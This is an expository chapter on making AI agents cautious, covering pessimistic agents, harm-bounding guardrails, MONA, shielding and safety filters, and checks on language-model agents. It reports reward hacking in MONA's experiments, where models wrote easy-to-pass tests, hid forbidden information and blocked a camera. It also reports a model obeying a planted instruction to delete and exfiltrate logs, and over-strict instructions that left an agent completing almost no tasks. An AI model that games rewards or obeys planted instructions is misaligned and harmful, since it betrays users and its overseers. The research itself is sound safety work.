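The agent that was about to delete an old mirror gave dangerous junctions a probability of 0.005, and its expected score for deleting was positive. With β = 0.99, the pessimistic agent considers only the world without junctions, so it deletes the mirror too. With β = 0.999, it also considers the world with junctions. Deleting then has a worst case of −1,000, so the agent leaves the mirror alone or lets the mentor decide.

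Cohen and Hutter's main theorem covers events that nobody has singled out as dangerous. For any event in a broad class, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with probability at least 1 − δ, never cause the event's first occurrence. If the event does occur, the mentor will be in charge the first time it happens.

The proof uses a second world model that makes exactly the same predictions as the true one until the event first happens, and predicts no reward from then on. Observations before the event can't distinguish the two models, so if the second starts with a hundredth of the true model's weight, it keeps that ratio until then. As long as the second model is in the agent's set, the worst case for causing the event is that the agent gets no reward afterwards.

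How high β has to be depends on how far the twin's weight can fall. Evidence from the real world rarely counts heavily against the true model, and the probability that the true model's weight ever falls to δ times its starting value is at most δ. The same bound applies to the twin. If the twin starts with a weight of one in 100,000 and δ is 0.01, there is at least a 99 per cent probability that its weight stays above one in 10 million, and the agent is then sure to consider it if β is at least 0.9999999. With β that high, the agent must also consider other extremely improbable worlds, most of which have nothing to do with the real danger.

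The theorem also requires one of the agent's models to predict exactly what a true model of the world would, so an agent whose models all leave out junctions gets no protection. The mentor can set a bad precedent too. Once the mentor has deleted live files by accident, deleting them is no longer unprecedented, and the theorem doesn't rule out the agent doing the same.

No computer could run such an agent in a realistic world. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, call a related design "not remotely tractable", because it would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives. The pessimistic agent also has to find a policy that does well in the worst of these worlds. A version that needs less computation might train five world models and block any action that at least one of them predicts will cause harm. But models trained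 on the same data can all miss the same harm.

### Limiting the probability of harm

The same reasoning can produce a guardrail, which leaves the choice of action to some other system. Yoshua Bengio and others, in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), look for an upper bound on the probability that a proposed action will cause harm. They call each possible account of the world a theory. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory always keeps at least δ times its starting weight w. So the guardrail can examine every theory with at least that much weight and use the most alarming answer:

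P(harm, if the true theory is right) ≤ maximum, over theories T with weight at least δ × w, of P(harm, if T is right)

Suppose three theories about a command remain.

| Theory | Weight | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| The folder is an ordinary copy | 90% | 0.1% |
| Another program is using the folder | 9% | 1% |
| The folder contains junctions to live files | 1% | 60% |

The weighted average is 0.78 per cent, so a guardrail with a 5 per cent limit would allow the command. If the true theory started with a weight of 10 per cent and δ is 0.05, the guardrail must examine every theory with a weight of at least 0.5 per cent. That includes the third theory, so the bound is 60 per cent and the guardrail blocks the command.

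The bound can be far above the real risk, and usually will be if the folder is an ordinary copy. With many independent examples, wrong theories lose weight and the bound tightens. But an agent that meets new situations may never see the evidence that would rule out an alarming theory. The designers also don't know the starting weight of the true theory, so they must guess how far down the list to look.

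Bengio and colleagues use a different rule in their 2026 design for Scientist AI, the predictor that treats publishing a forecast as an intervention. The designers describe a harmful event H in ordinary language. Before releasing an output, the guardrail asks the predictor for the probability of H if the system releases it and the probability of H if the system withholds it. It compares the two in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and withholds the output if

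log-odds(H if released) − log-odds(H if withheld) ≥ α

where α is a margin that the designers set. The table uses natural logarithms and a margin of 0.5.

| Chance of harm if withheld | Chance of harm if released | Rise in log-odds | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.15% | 0.41 | Release |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.69 | Withhold |
| 50% | 60% | 0.41 | Release |

The rule compares releasing with withholding, so an already dangerous situation does not by itself block the system. But the rule allows a release that adds ten percentage points of risk (last row) and blocks one that adds a tenth of a point (second row). A designer who cares about the total number of people harmed might also want to limit the absolute increase in risk.

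Small increases in risk can also accumulate. If 100 outputs each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.1 and the effects add up, the odds rise by a factor of about 22,000, enough to turn a one-in-a-million risk into one of about 2 per cent. Each output would still have easily passed the check on single outputs. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit for the whole period of use. They acknowledge that the check on single outputs does not guarantee that the total stays within this limit, so a developer would have to establish or assume that it does.

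### What the safety argument leaves out

A guardrail like this is only as good as its predictor. Bengio and colleagues worry in particular about a predictor that underestimates harm in a systematic way, as if it wanted the harm to happen. They call a predictor dangerous if its use behind the guardrail would raise the risk of H by more than the overall limit, and prove that

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

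To define R, the paper groups predictors by how well they do on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training starts, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a million.

The theorem is useful only if C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that C should be small because training never rewards the predictor for what its forecasts bring about. For R, they consider a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot that could gradually harm 100 users over 100 critical replies each. To allow this harm, the guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000 replies. If 1 per cent of predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made them all would be 10^−20,000.

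Mistakes are often not independent, though. A predictor that has never learned how flattery can harm a vulnerable person might misjudge all 10,000 replies for the same reason. Bengio and colleagues say the figure is only an illustration and the theorem doesn't assume independence, but without independence we have little idea how small R is. Researchers could show R is too large by training many predictors and finding dangerous ones, but failing to find any would not prove that R is small.

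Bengio and colleagues also exclude honest mistakes that come from a lack of data or computing power. Their argument is about harms that require many coordinated errors or very large ones, and it does not settle whether the predictor's data are good enough to reveal the real dangers. The September deletion required only a single error, of the kind the argument excludes. The argument also leaves out deliberate misuse, inputs designed to fool the predictor, interactions between several predictors, and the safety of any agent built around the predictor.

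### Short-sighted agents and far-sighted judges

Designers can also make an agent cautious by having it maximise only near-term reward. Cohen and colleagues do this in a design they call intractable. The agent exchanges text with a human operator in a locked room and tries to maximise its reward for the current episode only. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends first, and any remaining steps earn nothing. By the time the agent's output can affect the outside world, the agent has already received all the reward it was trying to maximise, so it gains nothing by seizing power outside.

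The agent has no reason to avoid causing harm outside either. If the operator leaves with a plan that works on paper but would poison a river, the agent loses nothing, so it is as indifferent to the river as the robot was to the vase. Someone else has to judge what the plan will do later.

*MONA* (2025), by Sebastian Farquhar and others, makes that judgement part of training. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for rewards that arrive many steps later, so the agent can learn a long plan that exploits a flaw in the reward. Under MONA, an action gets credit only for its immediate reward and for the approval of an overseer, who judges how useful the action is likely to be in the long run.

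In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, and the final reward depended on whether the program passed. Suppose, for illustration, that a program passes thorough tests 60 per cent of the time and always passes trivial ones. Under ordinary training, thorough tests earn an average reward of 0.6 and trivial ones earn 1, so the model learns to write trivial tests. If an overseer gives thorough tests 0.8 and trivial ones 0.1, the model learns to write thorough tests under MONA. In the actual experiment, the model learned under ordinary training to write tests that were easy to pass, and its programs got worse, while MONA avoided this.

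Farquhar and colleagues found similar results in two other settings. In one, a model summarised loan applications and then used the summaries to decide on them. Ordinary training led it to hide information in the summary that it was not supposed to use, but MONA did not. In the other, an agent in a grid world had to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. The ordinary agent learned to block the camera with a box and push in more boxes for extra reward, whereas the MONA agent did the task as intended. The overseer didn't have to recognise any of these tricks, because the first step of each trick earned no credit for what came later.

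The language-model tasks had only two steps each, so they are weak evidence about agents that work for days. MONA also doesn't address harm from a single step, such as running one bad script. And it relies on the overseer, instead of the agent, to foresee consequences. An overseer who doesn't know about junctions will approve the script that follows them. Overseers will also reject a brilliant first move if they can't see its point. Training the overseer on how things turned out could bring back the original problem, because the agent would again get credit, indirectly, for whatever leads to a high final reward.

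### Does caution mean doing nothing?

An agent that is too cautious would rule out every option, including doing nothing, because each option goes badly in some conceivable world. A pessimistic agent that considered all of those worlds would have no reason to prefer one action to another.

A quantilizer always picks something that people might have done, so it doesn't get stuck doing nothing unless people do. But the cap that limits harm also makes it unreliable at tasks people rarely manage, because a successful plan can't become more than 1/q times as likely either. If people manage a task in one attempt out of four, a quantilizer with q = 0.25 and an accurate score will always manage it, but if they manage it once in a million attempts, one with q = 0.01 will manage it at most once in 10,000.

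The pessimistic agent relies on its mentor to make progress. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as the mentor, while the chance that it needs the mentor falls to zero. Cohen and colleagues prove similar results for the agent in the locked room. For this agent, the chance that the mentor takes over for an episode depends on how much the agent expects to learn from it. Because the agent starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, it has less to learn over time and needs the mentor less, so one mentor could eventually serve many copies. But the agent needs the mentor most at the start and in unfamiliar situations, where a person may not know what is safe either.

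The Scientist AI guardrail blocks an output only if releasing it is worse than withholding it by a set margin. This works well for a system that answers questions, because people can usually do without an answer. But an agent halfway through repairing a database can't safely stop, so it needs a fallback policy, which is a safe course of action prepared in advance.

An agent can also ask the user which changes are acceptable. Shun Zhang, Edmund Durfee and Satinder Singh proposed a method for this in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (2018). Their agent divides the features of its surroundings into those it may change, those it must not change and those it has no instructions about. It leaves the last group alone unless the user gives permission, and it can ask about a few of them before it starts. It chooses the questions that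 minimize its regret, which is the reward it would miss compared with knowing all the answers.

Suppose a robot can choose among three routes and may ask one question. The long route earns 4 points and changes nothing. Crossing the carpet earns 10 but dirties it, and going through the study earns 9 but leaves the door open.

| Question | If yes | If no | Largest possible regret |
|---|---|---|---|
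| May I dirty the carpet? | Crosses it for 10, regret 0 | Long route for 4, regret up to 5 | 5 |
| May I leave the door open? | Uses the study for 9, regret up to 1 | Long route for 4, regret up to 6 | 6 |

The robot should ask about the carpet. There are 4,060 ways to choose three questions about 30 uncertain features, so the method first drops the features that no worthwhile plan would change. In Zhang, Durfee and Singh's experiments, the method was much faster than a more exhaustive search and found better questions than the best existing shortcut.

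Asking a person avoids most of the paralysis, because a forbidden plan becomes allowed once the person agrees to a dirty carpet. It works for effects that the agent can foresee but can't judge. The robot can't ask about the carpet unless it knows that crossing will leave dirt.

Asking also lets the designers change the score after the agent has learned about the world. Fixing it beforehand is one of the conditions behind the catastrophes that Marklund and colleagues describe. The agent on the energy grid could ask whether it may loosen the safety thresholds, and the engineers could correct its score when they saw what it was doing. Marklund and colleagues suggest both measures, but leave open when such continual correction would be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

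## Can a short look ahead secure long-run safety?

A car heading for a wall has no time to ask a person what to do, but it can brake, which is its fallback policy. When an agent has a fallback policy, a checker only has to confirm before each step that the fallback would still work afterwards, and doesn't have to predict what the agent will choose later.

### Braking in time

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs four seconds to stop, and its stopping distance is

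speed² / (2 × braking) = 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres

The agent driving the car chooses a new action every 0.1 seconds. If it holds its speed for one step, the car travels 2 metres and then needs another 40 metres to stop, so the checker should allow this action only if the wall is at least 42 metres away. If the agent instead accelerates at 3 metres per second squared, the car travels slightly more than 2 metres and reaches 20.3 metres per second, which raises the stopping distance to 41.2 metres. The wall must then be at least 43.2 metres away.

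| Distance to the wall | Hold speed (needs 42 metres) | Accelerate (needs 43.2 metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 metres | Allow | Allow |
| 43 metres | Allow | Block |
| 41 metres | Block | Block |

At 41 metres, the checker overrides the agent and brakes. These checks are enough to keep the car from ever hitting the wall, as a proof by induction shows:

1. The car starts in a state from which braking is safe, such as being parked.
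2. Suppose braking is safe from the current state. If the checker allows the agent's action, it has confirmed that braking will be safe from the next state too.
3. If the checker blocks the action, the car brakes. Braking was safe from the current state, so continuing to brake is safe from the next one.
4. Braking is therefore safe from every state the car reaches, however long it drives.

The proof doesn't depend on the agent's policy, so it holds even for a neural network that nobody understands or an agent that is trying to crash. In the database example, the verdict depended on the check's assumptions about the agent's later actions. But if a guardrail can itself switch on the backup whenever the agent stops or runs out of time, it can allow the first step without any information about how the agent usually behaves.

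The checker looks only a short way ahead at the agent's choices, but it still has to simulate the fallback to its end, which here means four seconds, or 40 steps. The fallback has just one action at each step, so this takes 40 updates. If the agent could choose from ten actions at each step, searching through everything it might do in the same four seconds would mean checking 10^40 sequences.

The method fails without the fallback. A checker that looked only for a collision within the next 0.1 seconds would let the car keep its speed until the wall was 2 metres away, which is 38 metres too late to start braking.

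### Safe sets, shields and filters

The fallback must also end in an invariant safe set, which is a set of safe states that the system never leaves as long as it follows the fallback policy. For the car, the parked states form such a set.

In a small system, a computer can work out in advance the states from which the system can stay safe forever. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) calls the resulting guardrail a shield. In one example, a hot-water tank holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Once the inlet valve opens, it has to stay open for at least three seconds, and it lets in up to 2 litres per second. The outflow may be zero during that time, so opening the valve can add 6 litres. The shield therefore forbids opening it when the level is above 93 litres.

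The computer builds the shield by treating the problem as a game against an environment that always does the worst the model allows. It starts with all the safe states, removes those from which the environment could force the system out of the set, and repeats this until none are left to remove. The remaining states form an invariant safe set, and the shield permits only actions sure to keep the system inside it. The tank's game has 602 states, and the computer built the shield in less than a second. In a simulated driving test, an ordinary learning agent was still crashing at the end of training, whereas a shielded one never crashed and learned faster.

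Larger systems have too many states for this. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) proposes model predictive shielding, which checks only the state the agent is about to enter. It simulates the fallback from that state, as in the braking example, and classifies the state as recoverable if the fallback reaches the invariant set within a fixed number of steps without passing through an unsafe state.

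Bastani tested this on a simulated cart that has to roll to the right while keeping a pole within 0.15 radians (about 9 degrees) of upright. A neural network learned the task in runs of 200 steps and kept the pole up in runs of that length even without a shield. In runs of 1,000 steps, the unshielded network spent almost no time in safe states, while the shielded one was safe 100 per cent of the time, though the cart travelled less far. A stricter shield that never let the cart leave the invariant set was just as safe, but the cart hardly moved. These results relied on an exact model of the cart.

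A predictive safety filter searches for a fallback plan instead of simulating a fixed one. *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) describes a version in which every plan must end in a set of states known to be safe, and the filter chooses the plan whose first action is closest to what the agent proposed. If the agent proposes accelerating at 3 metres per second squared when the wall is 43 metres away, a shield would brake, while a filter could reduce the acceleration to about 2.45, the most that still leaves room to stop. If the filter finds no new plan at a later step, the system follows the rest of the last plan it found.

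### When the model comes from data

A filter can fail if the system departs even slightly from the filter's model, because the system may then reach a state where no valid plan exists. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) adds a second calculation that always has a solution and steers the system back to states where the original filter works.

Other researchers have the system learn its model and track how uncertain that model is. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) draws a region around each predicted state that should contain the true state with a chosen probability. The agent may act only if the whole region stays safe and the fallback brings all of it into the invariant set. The induction is then weaker, because the small risks at each step add up. With a risk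 of one in 10,000 per step, 1,000 steps can carry a total risk of up to 10 per cent. The permitted risk per step has to keep shrinking for the total to stay below a limit forever.

On one obstacle course, Goodall and Belardinelli's shielded agent scored 22.9 and broke no safety rule once its model was accurate, though it broke some early in training, when the model was poor. An agent that was only penalized for violations scored 34.2 and broke the rule every time. In the hardest test, which required a simulated one-legged robot to hop forward, the shield overrode the agent at every step. The robot earned the full bonus for staying upright and nothing for moving forward. The known invariant set was too small for the robot to do anything useful.

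Neural networks can model more complicated systems, but their errors are harder to estimate. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety filter that uses several networks and requires every fallback plan to stay where the networks' predictions agree. In simulations of a pendulum, a cart with a pole and a drone, the filter had fewer safety violations than an earlier neural-network filter. However, making it run required simplifications that break its formal guarantee.

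Agreement between models is also of little use if they all receive the same bad data. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a filter can fail along with the planner it checks when both use the same corrupted camera stream or map.

### Fallbacks for language-model agents

Most guardrails for language models refuse when they detect danger. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, point out that refusing to steer a car towards safety can cause a crash. They trained a small language model to predict whether an action would make a later failure unavoidable and, if so, to choose a better action.

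One guardrail that Pandya and colleagues tested in a driving simulation had learned to recognise only actions that would cause a crash at the next step, 0.1 seconds ahead. They paired it with a recovery policy that reached the goal safely in 81.9 per cent of runs when it drove alone. The combination was hardly better than no guardrail, because the warnings came too late for the recovery policy to do anything. Training the warning and the recovery together worked better, but their own model still failed in 18.8 per cent of runs when it drove alone, and it tended to overestimate its ability to recover.

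In tasks other than driving, an agent can also reach a point where failure is unavoidable. In Pandya and colleagues' shopping test, an agent had to get a basket below $50 and could remove at most five items before checkout. One model removed items without accounting for the larger ones that would remain, and ran out of removals while still over budget.

A guardrail can also come with a mathematical bound on the risk of irreversible harm. Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, reduce an agent's situation to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether it has permission to write files. From logs of past jobs, they estimate how each type of action changes those facts, with a margin of error. They calculate the highest possible risk of irreversible harm within a fixed number of steps, assuming the agent always picks the most dangerous permitted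 action. The guardrail narrows the set of permitted actions until this risk is below a chosen limit. As a fallback, it halts the agent and hands over to a person.

The logs don't have to contain any accidents. In a simulated file system, Baheri and Wei used logs of 4,000 jobs in which a competent agent never did anything dangerous. One guardrail assigned zero probability to dangers that weren't in the logs and certified that there was no risk, but an adversarial agent caused harm every time. Baheri and Wei's version treats an untried action as maximally uncertain, so it blocks the action if it could lead to harm.

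They then put the same guardrail around a scripted agent and six setups of small language models. In some jobs, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them to an outsider. The largest model obeyed in 31 of the 39 jobs where it encountered this instruction. With the guardrail, none of the 1,050 jobs ended in harm, and the largest model completed as many tasks as before. The guardrail raised a smaller model's completion rate from 3.3 to 38.7 per cent, because after a blocked command the model obtained the confirmation it had skipped.

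The bound can be well above the true risk. On a test grid where Baheri and Wei could calculate that risk, it was 0.9 per cent, while the certified bound was 7.2 per cent, and the guardrail ruled out about half of all moves. The bound also assumes that the chosen facts cover everything relevant to what happens next. Baheri and Wei's statistical test can show that a fact is missing, but passing it doesn't prove the list is complete.

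### Plans that an agent can abandon

An agent doing an open-ended task rarely has a ready-made way to stop safely, so someone has to build one into the plan. In the Arbital article on low impact, Yudkowsky describes abortable plans, which an agent can abandon partway with little lasting effect from the unfinished plan and the abort combined. For example, if an agent used self-replicating nanomachines to paint a car pink, an abortable plan would give every machine a self-destruct button.

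The agent in September could have built the new mirror next to the old one, pointed the developer's tools to it, tested it, and only then deleted the old copy. Until that deletion, it could have gone back by pointing the tools to the old mirror and removing the new one. The plan's only irreversible step would have come last, when the agent knew the most. But removing the new mirror is also a deletion, so the agent would have needed to check the fallback as carefully as the plan. If the new mirror also contained junctions and the agent removed it with the same script, going back would have destroyed live files.

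To build such plans, an agent has to know which steps it can undo. Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, estimate this from experience, without labelled steps. They train a neural network to predict which of two moments from the same recording came first. A whole vase always comes before the same vase in pieces, so the network learns to predict the order correctly, which suggests that breaking the vase is irreversible. An open door comes before a closed one about as often as after it, so the network does no better than chance. The agent then avoids actions if the network can too easily predict the order of the states before and after them. In simple test tasks, this eliminated side effects without using any reward.

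The method measures what agents have undone, which can differ from what they could undo. If nobody in the recordings ever restores an archived project, archiving looks irreversible. A harmless detail, such as a clock on the wall, can also make the order of two moments obvious. And reversible actions can do harm before they are undone, as when an agent switches off a hospital's records system for an hour.

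It is easier to undo a change in software than to restore a broken vase. An agent can save a copy of the current state (a snapshot), list a command's effects without carrying it out (a dry run), and return to the saved copy if something goes wrong (a rollback). *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) tested a prototype that takes a snapshot of the file system before an agent's commands run. Every rollback succeeded, and the protection added about 1.8 seconds, or 14.5 per cent, to each transaction. *Stratus* (2025) describes a team of agents that repair faults in cloud services and undo repairs that make things worse. On two benchmarks, its success rate was at least 1.5 times that of earlier agents, though the ability to undo was only one of several differences between them.

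A snapshot has to include everything the action can affect. In September, a snapshot of the old mirror alone would not have saved the lost files, because they were elsewhere. The snapshot also has to be stored where the agent can't delete it, unlike the backups that PocketOS reportedly lost along with its database.

### Where the induction breaks

Many fallbacks just stop the agent, which isn't always safe. Baheri and Wei assume that stopping is safe. That assumption suits an agent that reads and edits files, but an agent halfway through a database repair needs a fallback that takes further action, and the guardrail must be able to carry out that action even if the agent has crashed.

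Some actions have no fallback. For example, an agent can't undo an email once the recipient has read it. A guardrail can hold each message for ten minutes before sending it, and cancelling is a good fallback during that time. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) notes that, for ordinary programs, a monitor that can hold actions back and insert them later is more powerful than one that can only stop the program. But if the task is to send the email, the message has to leave eventually, and the decision then depends on whether its contents are harmful, which the induction can't determine.

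The guarantee also holds only if the world behaves as the model allows. Suppose the road is icy and the car can brake at only 2.5 metres per second squared, but the checker's model still uses 5. The car starts braking 40 metres from the wall and hits it at 14 metres per second, although every check passed. A cautious checker could use the lowest plausible braking rate and make the car start braking 80 metres away, but this works only if its designers have allowed for ice. Alshiekh and colleagues include the same condition in the game they use to construct a shield. If the environment does something that the model rules out, the shield wins, because it only has to work in worlds that fit the model.

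### Proving a bound on harm

The braking example contains a model of how the car moves, a rule that it must not hit the wall, and a proof that the checker enforces the rule. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose the same structure for powerful AI systems. Their framework needs a world model, a safety specification that defines harm mathematically, and a verifier that produces a proof, or at least a bound on the probability of harm. Finding the proof is difficult, but an AI system could do it. People could then check the proof with a much simpler program, so they would not have to trust the system that found it.

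The obvious objection is that there are too many states to check. A world described by 300 yes-or-no facts has about 10^90 states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A verifier that examines them one by one will run out of time before it finishes. If it groups similar states together instead, the result seems to depend on how well it groups them.

Dalrymple replies that a crude grouping can make a bound useless without making it false. The verifier can give each group a range of probabilities wide enough to cover every state in it, then calculate with the worst value in the range. Suppose a car brakes ten times on a trip. If the verifier groups dry and damp roads together, the chance of skidding might be between 0.1 and 0.4 per cent each time. The chance of at least one skid is then at most 1 − 0.996^10, or about 3.9 per cent. If the group also includes icy roads, the upper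 end might be 20 per cent, and the bound rises to 89 per cent. This bound is still true, but it is too high to justify approving the trip. Dalrymple's plan keeps a system switched off unless it has a good enough bound, so when the method fails, it yields no usable system.

This answers the objection about grouping, provided the ranges cover every state, but it doesn't make the calculation feasible. Dalrymple does not expect existing verification methods to scale either, and hopes that AI systems will find proofs that combine several kinds of argument. He thinks the hardest part is developing a mathematical language in which people can assemble a large world model from smaller ones.

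Critics have also asked how the specification could forbid an AI system from talking people into false beliefs, since recognising such manipulation seems to require a theory of good reasoning or of human values. Dalrymple would have people settle all questions of value while they write the specification. The powerful system would then only argue that a proposed policy meets it, using a world model that contains little about how people react to language. This might prevent accidental manipulation, but somebody could still misuse the system by adding a detailed model of human psychology.

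The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has backed Safeguarded AI, a programme based on these ideas, with £59 million. So far, researchers have demonstrated bounds for language-model agents only in far smaller worlds, such as Baheri and Wei's file system, which has four facts and six types of action. *What Can Be Enforced?* calls a guardrail "certified" if it enforces rules whose terms somebody has already fixed, or if it limits risk under stated assumptions about probability. The paper explicitly excludes the claim that the agent is safe in general.

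## What do today's AI agents check before they act, and what do they miss?

Outside such small worlds, another language model usually checks a language-model agent's actions. It can forecast what an action will lead to, or it can judge the action from the command and what the user asked for. Suppose an agent is about to delete old log files to free disk space. Judged from the command and the request, the deletion looks like routine maintenance. A forecast might also show that nobody will be able to trace what happened on the machine before today, which matters if an audit is coming.

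### Forecasting before each click

In *SafePred*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) built a forecasting guardrail for agents that operate ordinary computer programs by clicking and typing. They were worried about agents like one they observed setting up a Python project. Such an agent may get the project's code running by changing the version of Python that the whole system uses. But other programs depend on the old version, and repairing the damage can mean reinstalling the system.

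The guardrail works in a loop:

1. The agent proposes an action.
2. A language model, which serves as the world model, receives a text version of the current screen, the proposed action, the task, the agent's plan, its last few steps and a list of safety policies.
3. The world model writes a short-term forecast of what will change on the screen and a long-term forecast of how the action will affect the rest of the task, for example by creating an obstacle that nobody can undo.
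4. It lists the policies that the action would violate, and a fixed rule turns this list into a risk score.
5. If the score is low enough, the agent carries out the action. If not, the world model explains the problem, and the agent revises its plan and proposes something else, up to a maximum number of attempts.

The world model writes the long-term forecast directly from the current situation, based on how similar actions tend to turn out. It doesn't simulate the later steps one by one because Chen and colleagues consider such simulations unreliable. In one test, the agent was about to type the placeholder "password" at a prompt for an administrator's password. The world model predicted that a password entered this way could end up in logs or scripts. After the warning, the agent stopped and waited for a person to type the real password.

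Chen and colleagues tested the guardrail on an agent running GPT-4o, with 100 tasks from OS-Harm, a benchmark of desktop tasks. They used three measures, with a language model as the judge:

- Policy compliance is the share of tasks in which the agent followed the safety policies.
- Success is the share of tasks that the agent completed.
- Success under policy is the share of tasks in which it did both.

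They classed 44 tasks as having long-term risks, such as insecure code or passwords stored as plain text, and the other 56 as having short-term risks, including instructions planted on the screen. The table gives their percentages as numbers of tasks.

| Guardrail | Long-term: complied | Completed | Both | Short-term: complied | Completed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 10 | 10 | 46 | 12 | 12 |
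| General safety instructions | 44 | 1 | 1 | 51 | 15 | 14 |
| Policies written into the prompt | 41 | 8 | 7 | 51 | 9 | 7 |
| HarmonyGuard (judges the current action) | 41 | 3 | 3 | 52 | 21 | 20 |
| SafePred | 44 | 11 | 11 | 55 | 24 | 23 |

SafePred succeeded on 25 per cent of the long-term tasks. The paper lists 35 per cent, but that is SafePred's success rate for all 100 tasks, and 24 of those 35 successes were on short-term tasks, which leaves 11 on long-term ones.

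The second row shows why compliance is a poor measure by itself. With general safety instructions in its prompt, the agent complied in all 44 long-term tasks but completed only one (2.3 per cent). Chen and colleagues think the instructions kept the agent safe but didn't cover how to continue.

On the 44 tasks involving long-term risks, the agent complied in all 44 and completed 11 with SafePred, compared with 41 and 10 without a guardrail. When Chen and colleagues removed SafePred's long-term forecast, the results fell back to 41 and 10. This suggests that the forecast accounts for the improvement, but three tasks are weak evidence, and the benchmark left no room for a larger gain in compliance. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks rarely include harms that build up or appear late.

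Part of the benefit comes from telling the agent what is wrong. Without the world model's explanations, the agent still complied in all 44 long-term tasks but completed only seven. In another test, where the guardrails only labelled single steps from recorded web sessions as safe or unsafe, SafePred was right 90.6 per cent of the time and HarmonyGuard 89.5 per cent. The risks in that test were planted instructions, which are visible at once, so forecasting could add little.

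With SafePred, the agent also took almost three times as long and used 86 per cent more tokens (the units of text that a language model processes). When Chen and colleagues replaced the world model with a much smaller one that they had trained on larger models' forecasts, the agent complied in 94 of the 100 tasks but completed only 23, one more than it did without a guardrail.

### How far ahead the forecasts hold

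A world model that writes out later steps has to get each of them right. Mei, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *R-WoM*, tested three language models on this, using websites and desktop programs. In the first test, a model received the current page and an action, then picked the real next page from two similar ones. The models were right 77 to 86 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In the second test, they wrote a complete plan for a task, and a language model compared it with a tutorial for the same program. Between 50 and 65 per cent of the plans matched. When the models could look up tutorials first, 85 to 95 per cent matched.

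Errors in single steps can compound quickly. If a model predicts each step correctly 86 per cent of the time, and mistakes are independent, it gets two steps in a row right 74 per cent of the time and ten steps 22 per cent of the time. These figures are probably optimistic, because describing the next page is harder than picking it from two options.

Mei and colleagues also varied how many steps an agent looked ahead before choosing an action. Without tutorials, looking ahead helped up to two steps, but beyond that the agent completed fewer tasks. With tutorials, three steps worked best. These experiments used old models and measured task completion rather than avoidance of harm. A later comparison used Claude Sonnet 4.5 on desktop tasks for which no tutorials existed. The agent completed 45.8 per cent of them with no look-ahead, 46.4 per cent with plain look-ahead, and 49.3 per cent when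 it could also consult tutorials that the researchers had generated from recordings of other tasks. Today's models can probably look further ahead, but accurate information about the particular program is still likely to improve their forecasts.

In *Computer-Using World Model*, Guan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a world model to predict just one step ahead in Word, Excel and PowerPoint. The model first describes in words what an action will change, then draws the next screen. For example, an agent that has to protect a workbook with a password can compare the predicted screens for clicking several buttons.

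Another model, GPT-5, scored each description against the real change. It gave 1, 0.5 or 0 for each part of the screen and weighted the most important parts more heavily. The average score rose from 0.60 before training to 0.69 afterwards. The researchers also tested whether an agent would choose the same next action from the description as from the real screen. On a scale from 0 to 1, with half of the score for choosing the right target, agreement was 0.56 for one agent and 0.47 for another. So even one step ahead, in familiar office software, the forecast often lost information that the agent needed.

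The predicted screens still helped a little. GPT-4o chose the right action in 47.2 per cent of cases with them and 45.6 per cent without. Agents usually made worse choices when given both the description and the picture than when given the picture alone, perhaps because the two sometimes contradicted each other.

A wrong forecast can let a harmful action through, as Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues (2026) warn in *False Prophets*. This is more likely when an agent compares many options, because the search can favour actions whose outcomes the world model predicts too optimistically (*Towards Safe World Models*). For example, if an agent has five harmful options and the model independently overlooks the harm in each one 10 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one looks safe is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41 per cent.

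### Judging the action as it stands

Claude Code's auto mode sorts actions into three tiers without forecasting their consequences in detail. Anthropic introduced it to replace the prompts that asked users to approve each command, because people stop paying attention when they have to approve everything.

| Tier | Actions | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading and searching files, and anything the user's own rules allow | The action runs |
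| 2 | Writing and editing files inside the project folder | The action runs |
| 3 | Everything else, such as shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project | A classifier reviews the action first |

In auto mode, edits inside the project skip the classifier because people can review and reverse them through version control. Auto mode also suspends any user rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, since the most dangerous commands would otherwise bypass the classifier.

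The classifier is a language model that reviews each action in up to two stages. In the first stage, it answers only yes or no to whether to block the action, with instructions to answer yes if in doubt. If the answer is no, the action runs. If the answer is yes, the classifier reviews the same information again, reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision. As in Russell and Wefald's theory of when to stop thinking, the longer computation happens only when it could change the result.

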